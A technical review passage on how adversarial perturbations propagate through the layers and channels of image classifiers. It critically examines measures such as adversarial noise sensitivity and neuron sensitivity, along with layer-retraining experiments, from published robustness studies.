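Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, wanted to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still work on new data. They argued that if later layers tolerate noise, one can compress a network to far fewer numbers without changing its answers much, and a network that compresses well has less room to memorise. They defined the noise sensitivity of a layer or group of layers $M$ at input $x$ as

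$$\psi(M, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{\|M(x + \eta\|x\|) - M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right]$$

This is the squared relative change, averaged over random noise $\eta$ instead of measured for one attack. If $M$ is a matrix with $n$ inputs and $\eta$ has variance 1 in each entry, the expression simplifies to $\|M\|_F^2\|x\|^2 / \|Mx\|^2$. The noise entering the layer is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as $x$. Taking the square root and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ therefore gives the factor by which the layer changes the relative size of the noise:

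$$\frac{\|M\|_F/\sqrt{n}}{\|Mx\|_2/\|x\|_2}$$

The numerator is the layer's average amplification of random directions, and the denominator is its amplification of the real input. Noise shrinks relative to the input when the layer amplifies the input more than it amplifies a typical direction. In the earlier example of a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 equal to 1, the relative size of the noise falls to roughly a tenth of what it was if the real input lies along the direction that the matrix amplifies by 10.

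Arora and colleagues observed that noise fades as it passes through a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They added noise with a norm equal to 10% of a layer's input norm and tracked the relative error through the later layers, where it fell rapidly. The trained layers suppressed noise much better than layers with random weights did, especially from layer 8 onwards.

Adversarial perturbations behave differently. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao et al. (2017) tried to clean attacked images before passing them to Inception v3. They trained their first denoisers to reproduce the clean pixels. On images attacked with a budget of 16/255, the better one cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

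Liao and colleagues plotted the relative change at each layer, averaged over 30 images and measured with the 1-norm (the sum of absolute values). The perturbation left by the denoiser was small at the input but grew through the layers. At the top layer it was almost as large as the perturbation from an attack with no denoising, and far larger than the effect of Gaussian noise. They called this the error amplification effect. They then trained a denoiser to make the classifier's final scores for the denoised image match those for the clean image, which raised accuracy to 69.2%. The relative change at the top layer fell close to the level for random noise, even though these denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones.

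The relative change at the top layer thus explained the accuracy far better than the pixel error did. The top layer is one step from the prediction, so this result is not very surprising. The experiment gives no reason to think that a large change at a middle layer is equally harmful.

### Using ANS to set bit-widths

Panda focused on middle layers. The experiment used a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 to 2,000 of the training images using FGSM with a budget of 0.05. ANS was highest between layers 4 and 10, with peaks at layers 5 and 7. The numbering counts pooling layers, so the peaks are at the fourth and fifth convolutional layers.

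As a check, Panda set random activations in a layer to zero and measured accuracy on attacked images. Accuracy dropped sharply for layers 5 and 7 but slowly for layers 15 and 17, which had low ANS. With 99.99% of the activations zeroed, accuracy was still about 31% for layer 15 and 28% for layer 17.

Those last two figures are puzzling. In the common CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19, the two layers output 8,192 and 2,048 numbers per image, so zeroing 99.99% of either layer's output would leave less than one number on average. The network should then give nearly the same answer for every image and be right about 10% of the time. The ablation probably left more of each layer intact than the description implies.

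A bigger problem is that zeroing a layer's activations measures how much the network depends on that layer for any purpose. When Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) repeated the ablation on clean images in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, accuracy again fell steeply for high-ANS layers and gradually for low-ANS layers. The test therefore does not show that high-ANS layers are particularly vulnerable to attacks.

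QUANOS, Panda's quantization method, uses ANS to decide how many bits to give each layer's weights and activations. It starts with a 16-bit network trained for about 30 passes over the data, measures ANS, and sets the number of bits in layer $l$ to

$$k_l = 16 - \text{round}(16 \times \text{ANS}_l)$$

Training then continues at the new precision. If three layers have ANS values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the rule subtracts 11, 6 and 14 bits and leaves 5, 10 and 2. High-ANS layers are assumed to contribute most to the adversarial gradient, so rounding them coarsely should disrupt the attack. The rule fails at an ANS of about 0.97, where a layer would get no bits, and the definition of ANS does not keep it below 1.

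The resulting VGG-19 used about 5 bits per layer on average. It had almost the same clean accuracy as a network with 5 bits in every layer (90.7% against 90.5%), and Panda reported about 10% higher robustness to FGSM and 15% to PGD. To show that ANS chose the right layers, Panda would need to compare the mixed-precision network with one that has the same bit-widths in a different order.

Lin and colleagues rounded the first layer's activations in a Wide ResNet to 3 bits and compared the relative change caused by attacks before and after rounding. Rounding reduced the change for small attack budgets but increased it for budgets above 3/255. A small change often disappears because the value still rounds to the same number, while a larger one can push the value to the next rounding level. The relative change also grew with depth, so they concluded that rounding hidden layers makes attacks more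 effective. Under FGSM at 8/255, accuracy fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% with 5 bits and 14.1% with 3.

If Lin and colleagues are right, QUANOS rounds most coarsely in the layers where rounding does the most damage. Yet Panda found the QUANOS network more robust than its 16-bit version, possibly because the attacks on QUANOS were weak. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack needs a substitute derivative, and a poor substitute makes the network look safer than it is. In *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021) object that Panda measured ANS only with FGSM and tested the quantized network only with attacks computed on that network. Attacks transferred from an unquantized network would have been a useful check.

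They also object that ANS ignores the error from rounding. If rounding changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ and an attack changes its input from $x$ to $x + \Delta x$, the layer's output (before any nonlinear step) changes by

$$W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x$$

ANS is measured before rounding, so it covers only the first term, and the second can be very large. Song and colleagues stored every layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 3-bit weights, and its clean accuracy fell from 87.27% to 19.84%. Giving extra bits to selected layers raised it to 83.66%. They chose those layers using norms of the weights and of the rounding error. These norms do not depend on any particular attack, but they are worst-case measures and may be far from what real inputs produce.

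### Separating a layer's effect from accumulated change

Bakiskan and colleagues used the PSR to compare ordinary training with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They tested with a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. They computed the PSR after every convolutional layer and plotted its mean in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a ratio of 0.1 is −20 and a ratio of 1 is 0. The perturbation grew as it passed through the ordinary network, while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two curves widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly afterwards.

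Bakiskan and colleagues took this as support for their main finding, from training only part of a network adversarially, that early layers matter most for robustness. They ran each experiment only once and gave no error bars. But their focus on where the gap widens is sensible, because the height of the curve at a layer includes everything that happened before it. The rise from one layer to the next is a better guide to what that layer did. In a network without shortcut connections, writing $\Delta a_k$ for the change in layer $k$'s activations,

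$$\frac{r_k}{r_{k-1}} = \frac{\|\Delta a_k\| / \|\Delta a_{k-1}\|}{\|a_k\| / \|a_{k-1}\|}$$

This factor is the layer's amplification of the perturbation divided by its amplification of the clean signal. It equals 1 when the layer amplifies both equally, however large $r_k$ is.

Panda's results show how much difference this makes. Reversing the bit-width rule gives the approximate ANS of each layer in the partly trained VGG-19. The table lists some of these values, and its layer numbers don't count pooling layers.

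| Layer | Bits | Implied ANS | Factor over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.44 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.1 |

Layer 8 has one of the highest values in the network, but most of that change was already present at layer 7. Layer 2 increased the relative change more than any later layer did, and layer 11 reduced it. The implied values are accurate only to about 0.03 because the rule rounds to whole bits, but this error is too small to affect the conclusion. The peaks at layers 5 and 7, which Panda attributed to those layers, may also come partly from earlier layers. The values are also high in the last few layers, so the middle of the network was not uniquely sensitive.

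The factor still depends on the direction of the perturbation reaching the layer. That direction depends on the attack and the earlier layers, so the factor is not a fixed property of the layer.

### Detectors and training penalties

Sterneck and colleagues used ANS to decide where to attach a detector, a small classifier that labels a layer's activations as clean or attacked. Their printed formula omits the division by the clean activations. If they computed ANS that way, their values also depend on the number and size of a layer's activations. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, ANS peaked at layers 4 and 7. A detector after layer 7 performed better on attack strengths it had not been trained on than one after layer 15, where ANS was low, but this compares only two layers, which also differ in depth and size. Layers 18 to 20 also had high ANS, yet removing their activations barely affected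 accuracy, which is why Sterneck and colleagues call ANS a heuristic.

AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. On CIFAR-100, a detector in a ResNet-18 had an AUC of at least 0.999 for attacks computed on that network. For attacks transferred from a VGG-19, the AUC was 0.364 at the weakest setting and 0 at the two strongest, where the detector rated every clean image as more suspicious than every attacked one. On CIFAR-10, detection of transferred attacks was perfect. A detector at a sensitive layer can therefore learn to recognise attacks computed on its own network without learning to recognise transferred ones.

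*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* builds the ratio into training. Its layer vulnerability score is $r_k$ with the 2-norm, averaged over a batch. The network has two hidden layers and classifies internet traffic as normal or malicious. During training, the score fell from 0.1562 to 0.1247 for layer 1 and from 0.1715 to 0.1140 for layer 2. The paper describes layer 1 as the more vulnerable throughout, although layer 2 had the higher score at the start. Dividing layer 2's score by layer 1's suggests that layer 2 itself increased the relative change by only about 10% at the start and reduced it by about 9% at the end.

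The training method adds a penalty of $0.3 \sum_l w_l\, r_l$ to the loss, with learned weights $w_l$. Since $r_l$ is positive, the easiest way to lower this penalty is to make the weights negative. They started at 1 and ended at about −19, so the term ended up rewarding larger changes in the activations. The paper interprets the slightly more negative weight for layer 1 as stronger protection, but a more negative weight rewards change more strongly. Accuracy under PGD rose from 28.7% for a baseline to 33.2%, but the method also added extra classifiers at each hidden layer, so the improvement does not show that the score helped.

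The paper also proposes to flag an incoming input as an attack when its score exceeds a threshold. But the score compares a clean input with its altered version, and a deployed system receives only one of the two. Sterneck and colleagues avoid this problem because their detector needs only the activations of the input it receives.

### Normalisation, ReLU zeros and the choice of norm

Dividing by the clean activations removes the effect of a layer's scale but not of shifts in its activations. Batch normalisation, a standard step in these networks, shifts activations by subtracting an average from each channel. Suppose an attack changes two activations from (10, 11) to (10, 12), a relative change of 6.7%. After subtracting 10 from each, the activations go from (0, 1) to (0, 2), a relative change of 100%. The perturbation is the same size and the subtraction loses no information, but the relative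 change is 15 times as large.

ReLU can raise or lower the relative change. If the activations go from (−3, 1) to (−3, 1.5), the relative change is 16% before ReLU and 50% after it, because ReLU removes the large negative number from the denominator. If the activations go from (−3, 1) to (−2, 1), the relative change is 32% before ReLU and zero after it. Bakiskan and colleagues measured directly after each convolution, while Lin and colleagues tested rounding after convolution, batch normalisation and a capped form of ReLU, so the heights of their curves are not comparable.

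The 1-norm and 2-norm can give very different relative changes when a perturbation concentrates on a few units. In a layer with 10,000 activations, all equal to 1, an attack that changes every activation by 0.01 produces a relative change of 1% in both norms. An attack that changes a single activation by 10 produces a relative change of 0.1% in the 1-norm and 10% in the 2-norm. A few badly disturbed units could therefore dominate Panda's 2-norm values but have little effect on Liao and colleagues' 1-norm curves.

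Labiosa and colleagues, who studied typing errors in language models, instead measured drift as one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and altered states. This measure ignores changes in length, and equals $r_k^2/2$ when the two states have the same length. They found that much of the early drift in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B had disappeared by the last layer, while drift in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B mostly built up with depth.

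Their results also suggest that models should not be ranked by such scores. On three kinds of typing error, drift at the last layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3 and only 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 still correctly answered 87% to 90% of the questions it had got right without the typing errors, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5. *SwitchX* (2020), which used ANS to evaluate networks on analogue hardware, also cautions that lower ANS does not always mean better robustness.

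### Dependence on the attack and the need for a noise baseline

Song and colleagues' objection to relying on FGSM would matter less if different attacks ranked the layers the same way. In Sterneck and colleagues' VGG-19, FGSM and PGD gave roughly the same ranking at several strengths, with peaks at layers 4 and 7.

A ResNet-18 experiment suggests that a layer's measured sensitivity may depend on the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a larger set of features of which only a few are active at a time, and counted the active features. Under FGSM, the count was about 1.3 times its clean value in the first layer but only 1.02 times in the last group of layers. Under PGD, it rose to 2.8 times in that last group. Someone using FGSM alone would have concluded that the last group was barely affected.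 The experiment counted features and did not measure relative activation change, so it does not prove that ANS would also differ between attacks.

A comparison with random noise would make any of these curves easier to interpret. Liao and colleagues included one, but Panda and Bakiskan and colleagues did not. Without it, a peak at layer 7 could mean that the attack exploits that layer, or simply that its clean activations are small and any disturbance looks large. For FGSM, a fair baseline is to move each pixel up or down at random by the full budget, which matches the attack in both Euclidean and max norm. Dividing one relative change by the other gives

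$$\frac{r_k^{\text{attack}}}{r_k^{\text{noise}}} = \frac{\|a_k(x + \delta_{\text{attack}}) - a_k(x)\|}{\|a_k(x + \delta_{\text{noise}}) - a_k(x)\|}$$

The clean activations cancel in this ratio, which removes the distortion from shifting them. The ratio measures how much more the attack disturbs the layer than noise of the same size does. Arora and colleagues found that the relative effect of random noise shrinks in later layers, so the ratio could rise with depth even where ANS is flat.

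## Measuring sensitive neurons and channels within a layer

Relative activation change gives one number for a whole layer, so a small change everywhere can score the same as a large change in a few places. Suppose a convolutional layer has 100 channels, where a channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces. The average change is 0.1 if an attack changes every activation by 0.1, but also if it changes the activations in ten channels by 1 and leaves the other ninety alone. An engineer might repair the ten channels one by one, while an even change would call for treating the whole layer.

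Averages can also mislead in practice. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) averaged the absolute change over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average of 0.077 and classified 13.8% of attacked images correctly. Pruning units during training cut the average to 0.037, but accuracy on attacked images rose only to 14.3%. Adversarial training without pruning gave a higher average than pruning did, 0.050, but much better accuracy, 49.9%.

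A pruned unit counts as zero change, and pruning had removed about three quarters of the units. If it removed the same share in every layer, the remaining units changed about twice as much on average as those in the ordinary network.

### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, scored each channel separately and treated it as one neuron. Let $a_{k,m}(x)$ be channel $m$ of layer $k$, $d$ the number of activations in it, and $x_i'$ the attacked version of image $x_i$. The neuron's sensitivity over $N$ images is

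$$\sigma_{k,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|a_{k,m}(x_i') - a_{k,m}(x_i)\|_1}{d}$$

Suppose a channel has four activations, and an attack on one image changes them from (1, 2, 0, 1) to (1, 4, 0, 3). The absolute changes sum to 4, so their average is 1. If the average for a second image is 0.5, the channel's sensitivity over the two images is 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by this score. In VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ResNet-18, the top 10% scored well above the rest, which suggests that attacks concentrate their effect in a minority of channels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* reports that adversarial examples activate channels more uniformly than natural images do, which is compatible with this concentration. For example, an attack that moves the average activations of two channels from (4, 0) to (4, 3) changes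 only one channel but makes the activations more even.

This score, like a layer's singular values, depends on how the weights are scaled, so a channel can also rank high only because its values are large. Zhang and colleagues also defined a sensitivity ratio, the relative change in a single channel's activations, measured in the 1-norm. This ratio removes the effect of scale but is unreliable when the channel's activations are close to zero.

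In their VGG-16, under PGD with a budget of 2/255, the ratio was 1.09 after the twelfth convolution and 20.60 after the ReLU that followed. They concluded that ReLU amplifies the error, but the ratio more likely rose because ReLU left its denominator, the clean activation, close to zero in some channels.

### Attacks aimed at ten different classes

To find out whether attacks with different goals disturb the same neurons, Zhang and colleagues used targeted PGD, which pushes an image towards one chosen wrong class. They attacked a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 towards each of its ten classes, and a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes towards ten of those classes picked at random. For each target class, they kept only the attacked images that the network assigned to that class, computed every neuron's sensitivity on them, and ranked the most sensitive neurons in each layer.

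This gave ten lists per layer, $\Omega^1$ to $\Omega^{10}$. The total Jaccard index ignores their order and divides the number of neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|\Omega^1 \cap \dots \cap \Omega^{10}|}{|\Omega^1 \cup \dots \cup \Omega^{10}|}$$

The Levenshtein similarity takes order into account. The Levenshtein distance between lists $A$ and $B$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and the similarity is

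$$S(A, B) = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}(A, B)}{|A| + |B|}$$

Zhang and colleagues averaged $S$ over all pairs of target classes. For example, the lists (7, 3, 12, 5) and (7, 12, 3, 9) share three of their five distinct neurons, so their Jaccard index is 0.6. Turning one list into the other takes three edits, so their Levenshtein similarity is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63.

The absolute Levenshtein scores are hard to interpret, so their trend across layers is more informative. By this formula, two lists of equal length can never score below 0.5, because turning one into the other never takes more edits than one list has entries. Yet Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.46 for two lists of equal length in a related comparison, so they must have computed it somewhat differently.

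On both datasets, the lists were very similar in the lower layers and diverged in the upper ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to lower layers responding to edges and textures, which matter for every class, while upper layers respond to features of particular classes.

The divergence in the upper layers is almost inevitable, since an attack that makes a network classify an image as "goldfish" has to raise the activations that contribute to that class. The overlap in the lower layers is more interesting, but it should be compared with two baselines, the first of which is chance. VGG-16 normally has 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last convolutional layers. If each list held 20 neurons, as in the related comparison, two random lists would share about six neurons in the first layer and fewer than one in the last. But chance would almost never put a neuron on all ten lists,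 so it cannot explain a high Jaccard index.

The other baseline is random noise. Channels with large activations would tend to rank near the top for any attack, so ranking the neurons by their response to noise would show how much of the overlap comes from large activations.

Even with both baselines, the experiment would show only that attacks with different targets disturb many of the same lower-layer neurons in one network. This suggests transfer, because an attack that disturbs general-purpose edge and texture detectors might also disturb similar detectors in other networks. But the experiment doesn't test a second network, and channel 12 of a VGG-16 has no obvious counterpart in a ResNet-18 until someone matches units between them. *NAT* (2025) comes closer to measuring transfer. It trained 512 perturbation generators, each aimed at a single neuron of a VGG-16, and tested their perturbations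 on a DenseNet121.

### Swapping attacked channels into a clean image

Sensitivity shows which channels an attack changes, but not which of those changes cause the error. Coppola and Lee (2024) investigated which changes do in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*. They computed a network's first-layer activations for a clean image and its attacked version, copied chosen channels from the attacked activations into the clean ones, and ran the rest of the network on the mixture.

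The experiment used only images that the network classified correctly when clean, so accuracy started at 100%. Auto-PGD, a self-tuning version of the PGD attack, reduced accuracy to 0% when it affected every channel. The table gives the largest drops found with only some of the channels swapped.

| Dataset | Network | First-layer channels | Channels swapped | Largest drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
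| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | 4-layer convolutional network | 16 | 7 | over 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 3 | 98 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 4 | over 50 |

Most of the 560 possible sets of three channels out of 16 had little effect on the ResNet-20, so the vulnerability of its first layer is very uneven. The effects of single channels are not additive, since three channels that each caused a loss of at most 19 points could together cause a loss of 98. Several perturbations that are harmless alone can together change the label.

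The worst three channels are sufficient to break the network, but they may not be necessary. Most combinations of seven swapped channels had large effects on the output, even though only about 6% of all seven-channel combinations include any particular three. Swapping in channels from an image with random noise would be a useful control, because a mixture of clean and altered channels may be a state that no real image produces.

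Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. The same combinations of channels moved the output scores most, but accuracy collapsed only when they swapped nearly all 16 channels. They attribute this to the perturbations being spread over more channels. A simpler explanation is that both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Such a perturbation barely crosses the boundary between classes, so removing part of it often restores the correct answer.

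They also found that channels whose filters have a larger Euclidean norm tended to be more vulnerable, and they suggest that these filters amplify adversarial noise more. But these filters also amplify the clean signal, and a ResNet-20 normally applies batch normalisation after the first convolution, which cancels each filter's overall scale. The norm probably reflects something else about these channels, such as how much the network relies on them.

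*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) gives some support for the idea that networks rely more on neurons with large weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, disturbing the weights of the 10% of neurons with the largest weights cut accuracy sharply, while disturbing other groups had almost no effect. The experiment did not attack the inputs.

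### Whether sensitive neurons are important

Zhang and colleagues compared sensitivity with importance in the layer just before the class scores. They defined a neuron's importance as its activation on the attacked image multiplied by its weight towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and importance averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across target classes. On ImageNet, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes.

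This correlation is modest, and it arises partly because a targeted attack succeeds by raising the activations of neurons with large weights towards the target, which increases both their change and their importance. This importance is also for the wrong answer. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *CIFS* that, in a normally trained ResNet-18, natural images mostly activated channels that supported the true class, while adversarial images amplified channels that counted against it. A channel can therefore change a lot under attack without being important for the correct prediction.

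Zhang and colleagues also scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons in VGG-16. Clean accuracy collapsed when they multiplied these outputs by about 0.7, whereas scaling randomly chosen other neurons by the same factor did little harm. Sensitive neurons seem to matter for ordinary images too. But the sensitive group may have had larger activations, in which case scaling it removed more signal. A fairer control would match the two groups by total activation.

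Their training experiment is better evidence that the ranking is useful. They adversarially trained a VGG-16 with an added penalty on changes in selected neurons of the upper convolutional layers, then attacked it using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Neurons penalised | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
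| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Penalising only the sensitive neurons worked better than penalising all neurons, but only by 1.7 points. The random selection was repeated three times, but the paper gives no spread for the other rows.

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) defines "neuron sensitivity" differently, as the smallest change to a neuron's output that flips the prediction. If the correct class leads a rival by 2 points, and a neuron has a weight of 0.2 towards the correct class and 0.7 towards the rival, its output must rise by 2/(0.7 − 0.2) = 4. A smaller required change means a more sensitive neuron. This measures the neuron's influence on the network's output, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how far an attack moves the neuron's own output.

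An error depends on both. Let $\Delta a_m$ be the change in neuron $m$ of the last hidden layer, and $w_{m,y}$ and $w_{m,r}$ its weights towards the correct class $y$ and a rival $r$. The correct class's lead changes by

$$\sum_m \Delta a_m \,(w_{m,y} - w_{m,r})$$

A neuron does harm only if the attack can move it and its two weights differ. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined these factors by multiplying each neuron's change under attack by the gradient of the attack's effect with respect to that neuron. In six robot-control models, restoring the top 0.36% of ranked neurons to their clean values removed 72% to 96% of the attack's effect.

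Suri and Evans hoped to improve robustness by removing the most sensitive neurons. Removing 20% of them instead lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, while removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. Madaan and colleagues had more success with a pruning method that raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 49.9% to 55.6%. Unlike Suri and Evans, who pruned by sensitivity alone, they chose which units to remove by the effect on the adversarial loss and kept training the network as they pruned.

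Suri and Evans also trained a VGG-19 to have fewer sensitive neurons, which cut the success rate of PGD from 99.9% to 49.5%. Their own attack on the network's 16 most sensitive neurons succeeded 66.9% of the time, so the PGD result overstates its robustness. Adversarial examples from an ordinary network also transferred to it at a high rate, so lowering this kind of sensitivity did not prevent transfer.

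Training can also affect the link between a kernel's importance and how much adversarial perturbations change its output. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) removed the first-layer kernels of a ResNet-50 one at a time to find which removals reduced accuracy most. Strong FGSM perturbations tended to change the outputs of these important kernels more than the others. Small perturbations affected the kernels more evenly as training went on.

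An attack can change which neurons are important. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, scored neurons in a 12-layer vision transformer by activation times gradient and compared the top 2% for clean and attacked images. The share of top neurons that appeared only under attack was small in the early layers, peaked at 60% to 70% in the later layers, and fell sharply at the end. In some later layers, a list of important neurons made from clean images would therefore miss most of those that matter under attack.

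## Finding which layers cause the vulnerability

To test whether a layer causes a network's errors, researchers have to change the layer and check whether the whole network becomes easier or harder to fool. A large disturbance at the layer, or strong amplification by it, does not prove that it causes the errors. Researchers have run such tests by retraining some of the layers, swapping stored statistics between networks and fine-tuning selected layers. Others have tried to infer whether a layer is responsible from the information it discards.

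### Retraining one part of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, split VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules at the points where the network reduces the image's resolution. They trained each network either conventionally, on clean images, or adversarially. They then picked a cut-off point, reset the weights on one side of it to random values and retrained that side with the other method, keeping the rest fixed. If robustness depends mainly on the early layers, adversarially retraining only those layers should make a conventionally trained network robust, and conventionally retraining only them should make an adversarially trained network vulnerable.

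Both predictions held on CIFAR-10. Conventional retraining of the first two modules removed the robustness of adversarially trained networks but barely changed their clean accuracy. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the benefit of adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers. The first layer gave the largest gain, but no single layer accounted for most of the total. They also tried every combination of modules, in case an early and a late module worked well together, but robustness still depended on the early ones.

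Later modules mattered more on larger images. On ImageNet, the middle modules were also dominant, possibly because the early modules contain few of the network's weights. It is therefore odd that the paper calls retraining only the early layers "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. The ImageNet results are the least certain, since they come from a single architecture and a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training with one-step attacks.

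Siddiqui and Breuel also reset single layers of a trained ResNet-50 without retraining. In the conventional CIFAR-10 network, resetting an early layer tended to raise accuracy under attack, which they took as further evidence that the early layers cause the vulnerability. But a network reduced to chance accuracy still scores about 10% under attack, while PGD can push an intact network to 0%, so some of the apparent robustness may simply reflect damage from the reset.

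### Judging layers by loss or by accuracy

Bakiskan and colleagues used a similar design on CIFAR-10 with a finer set of cut-offs. They trained a whole network, froze the layers on one side of the cut-off, then reinitialised and retrained the others. Because resetting and retraining layers changes a network even if the type of training stays the same, they retrained the reset layers both naturally (on clean images) and adversarially, and reported the difference. They let the frozen batch normalisation layers keep updating their running averages, because clean and attacked images produce different averages.

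The table shows results for a ResNet that was adversarially trained, then retrained on clean examples with its early layers frozen. The attack was the same 100-step PGD used in the PSR measurements.

| Convolutional layers kept from adversarial training | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 0.0% |
| First 5 | 19.8 | 1.4% |
| First 9 | 10.7 | 12.5% |
| First 13 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
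| All | 1.6 | 48.4% |

The first five layers contribute almost nothing when judged by accuracy. Bakiskan and colleagues considered this misleading and used the loss instead. In their example, a network choosing between two labels gives the wrong one a probability of either 0.51 or 0.99. Its accuracy is zero in both cases, but the error is much worse at 0.99. The loss falls steeply, almost exponentially, as soon as the early layers are adversarially trained, so they concluded that early layers matter most.

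That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. Keeping the first nine layers gives 75% of the total reduction in loss but only 26% of the total gain in accuracy. The loss also depends on the scale of the network's final scores. If a network is badly wrong, doubling all its scores roughly doubles the loss without changing any prediction. An average loss of 10.7 still means that the correct label typically gets a probability of about 1 in 46,000, so the reduction in loss would matter little to an attacker.

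The first nine layers contain only about 6% of the weights in a standard ResNet of this size, so even their contribution to accuracy is large relative to their number of weights.

### The order of training

Bakiskan and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, freezing the late layers and retraining the early ones. This allows comparison between networks with the same mix of natural and adversarial layers but a different training order. The table uses their ResNet results with the cut-off after the ninth convolutional layer.

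| Early layers | Late layers | Trained last | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Natural | Early | 52.0% | 29.8% |
| Natural | Adversarial | Late | 72.5% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial | Natural | Late | 89.5% | 12.5% |
| Natural | Adversarial | Early | 91.7% | 0.0% |

When a network's early layers are trained on clean images and its late layers on adversarial examples, its accuracy under attack depends on which part trained last, because those layers adapt to the frozen ones. Accuracy can be 17.5% if the late layers trained last, since they can learn to compensate for fragile early layers. It can be zero if the early layers trained last, since they can learn features that make robust late layers fail.

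The early layers still matter more for robustness when the training order is held fixed. When adversarial training came last, applying it to the early layers rather than the late ones gave 12 points more accuracy under attack. When natural training came last, keeping the adversarially trained early layers also gave a 12-point advantage. This is better evidence for the importance of early layers than the loss curves, but it comes from single runs at one cut-off. The 29.8% network's robustness also came with very low clean accuracy.

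Later layers can compensate for naturally trained early layers, but not when too many of the early layers are frozen. With the first five convolutional layers frozen after natural training, adversarial training of the rest still reached 43.1% accuracy under attack, close to the 48.4% of the fully adversarially trained network. With eleven frozen layers in the ResNet, or four in the VGG, the remaining layers failed to learn and the network did no better than random guessing. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation had grown so large by that depth that the later layers could not learn from their input.

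Retraining one layer at a time also showed that a single layer can make a robust network vulnerable. Natural retraining of only the first convolution in a robust ResNet cut its accuracy under attack from 48% to 14%, while natural retraining of only the last convolution cut it to 39%. Natural retraining of only the second convolution in the robust VGG left it with 2% accuracy under attack. However, adversarially retraining any one layer of a natural ResNet never raised its accuracy under attack above 10%, the level of random guessing.

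### Swapping stored statistics

A trained batch normalisation layer stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each channel and uses them to rescale new activations:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, used $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to compare layers without retraining. They first trained a robust VGG-16 by adding adversarial noise to its hidden layers. They then replaced $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in one layer at a time with the values from an ordinary VGG-16 and attacked each resulting network. Robustness fell most when they replaced the statistics of early layers.

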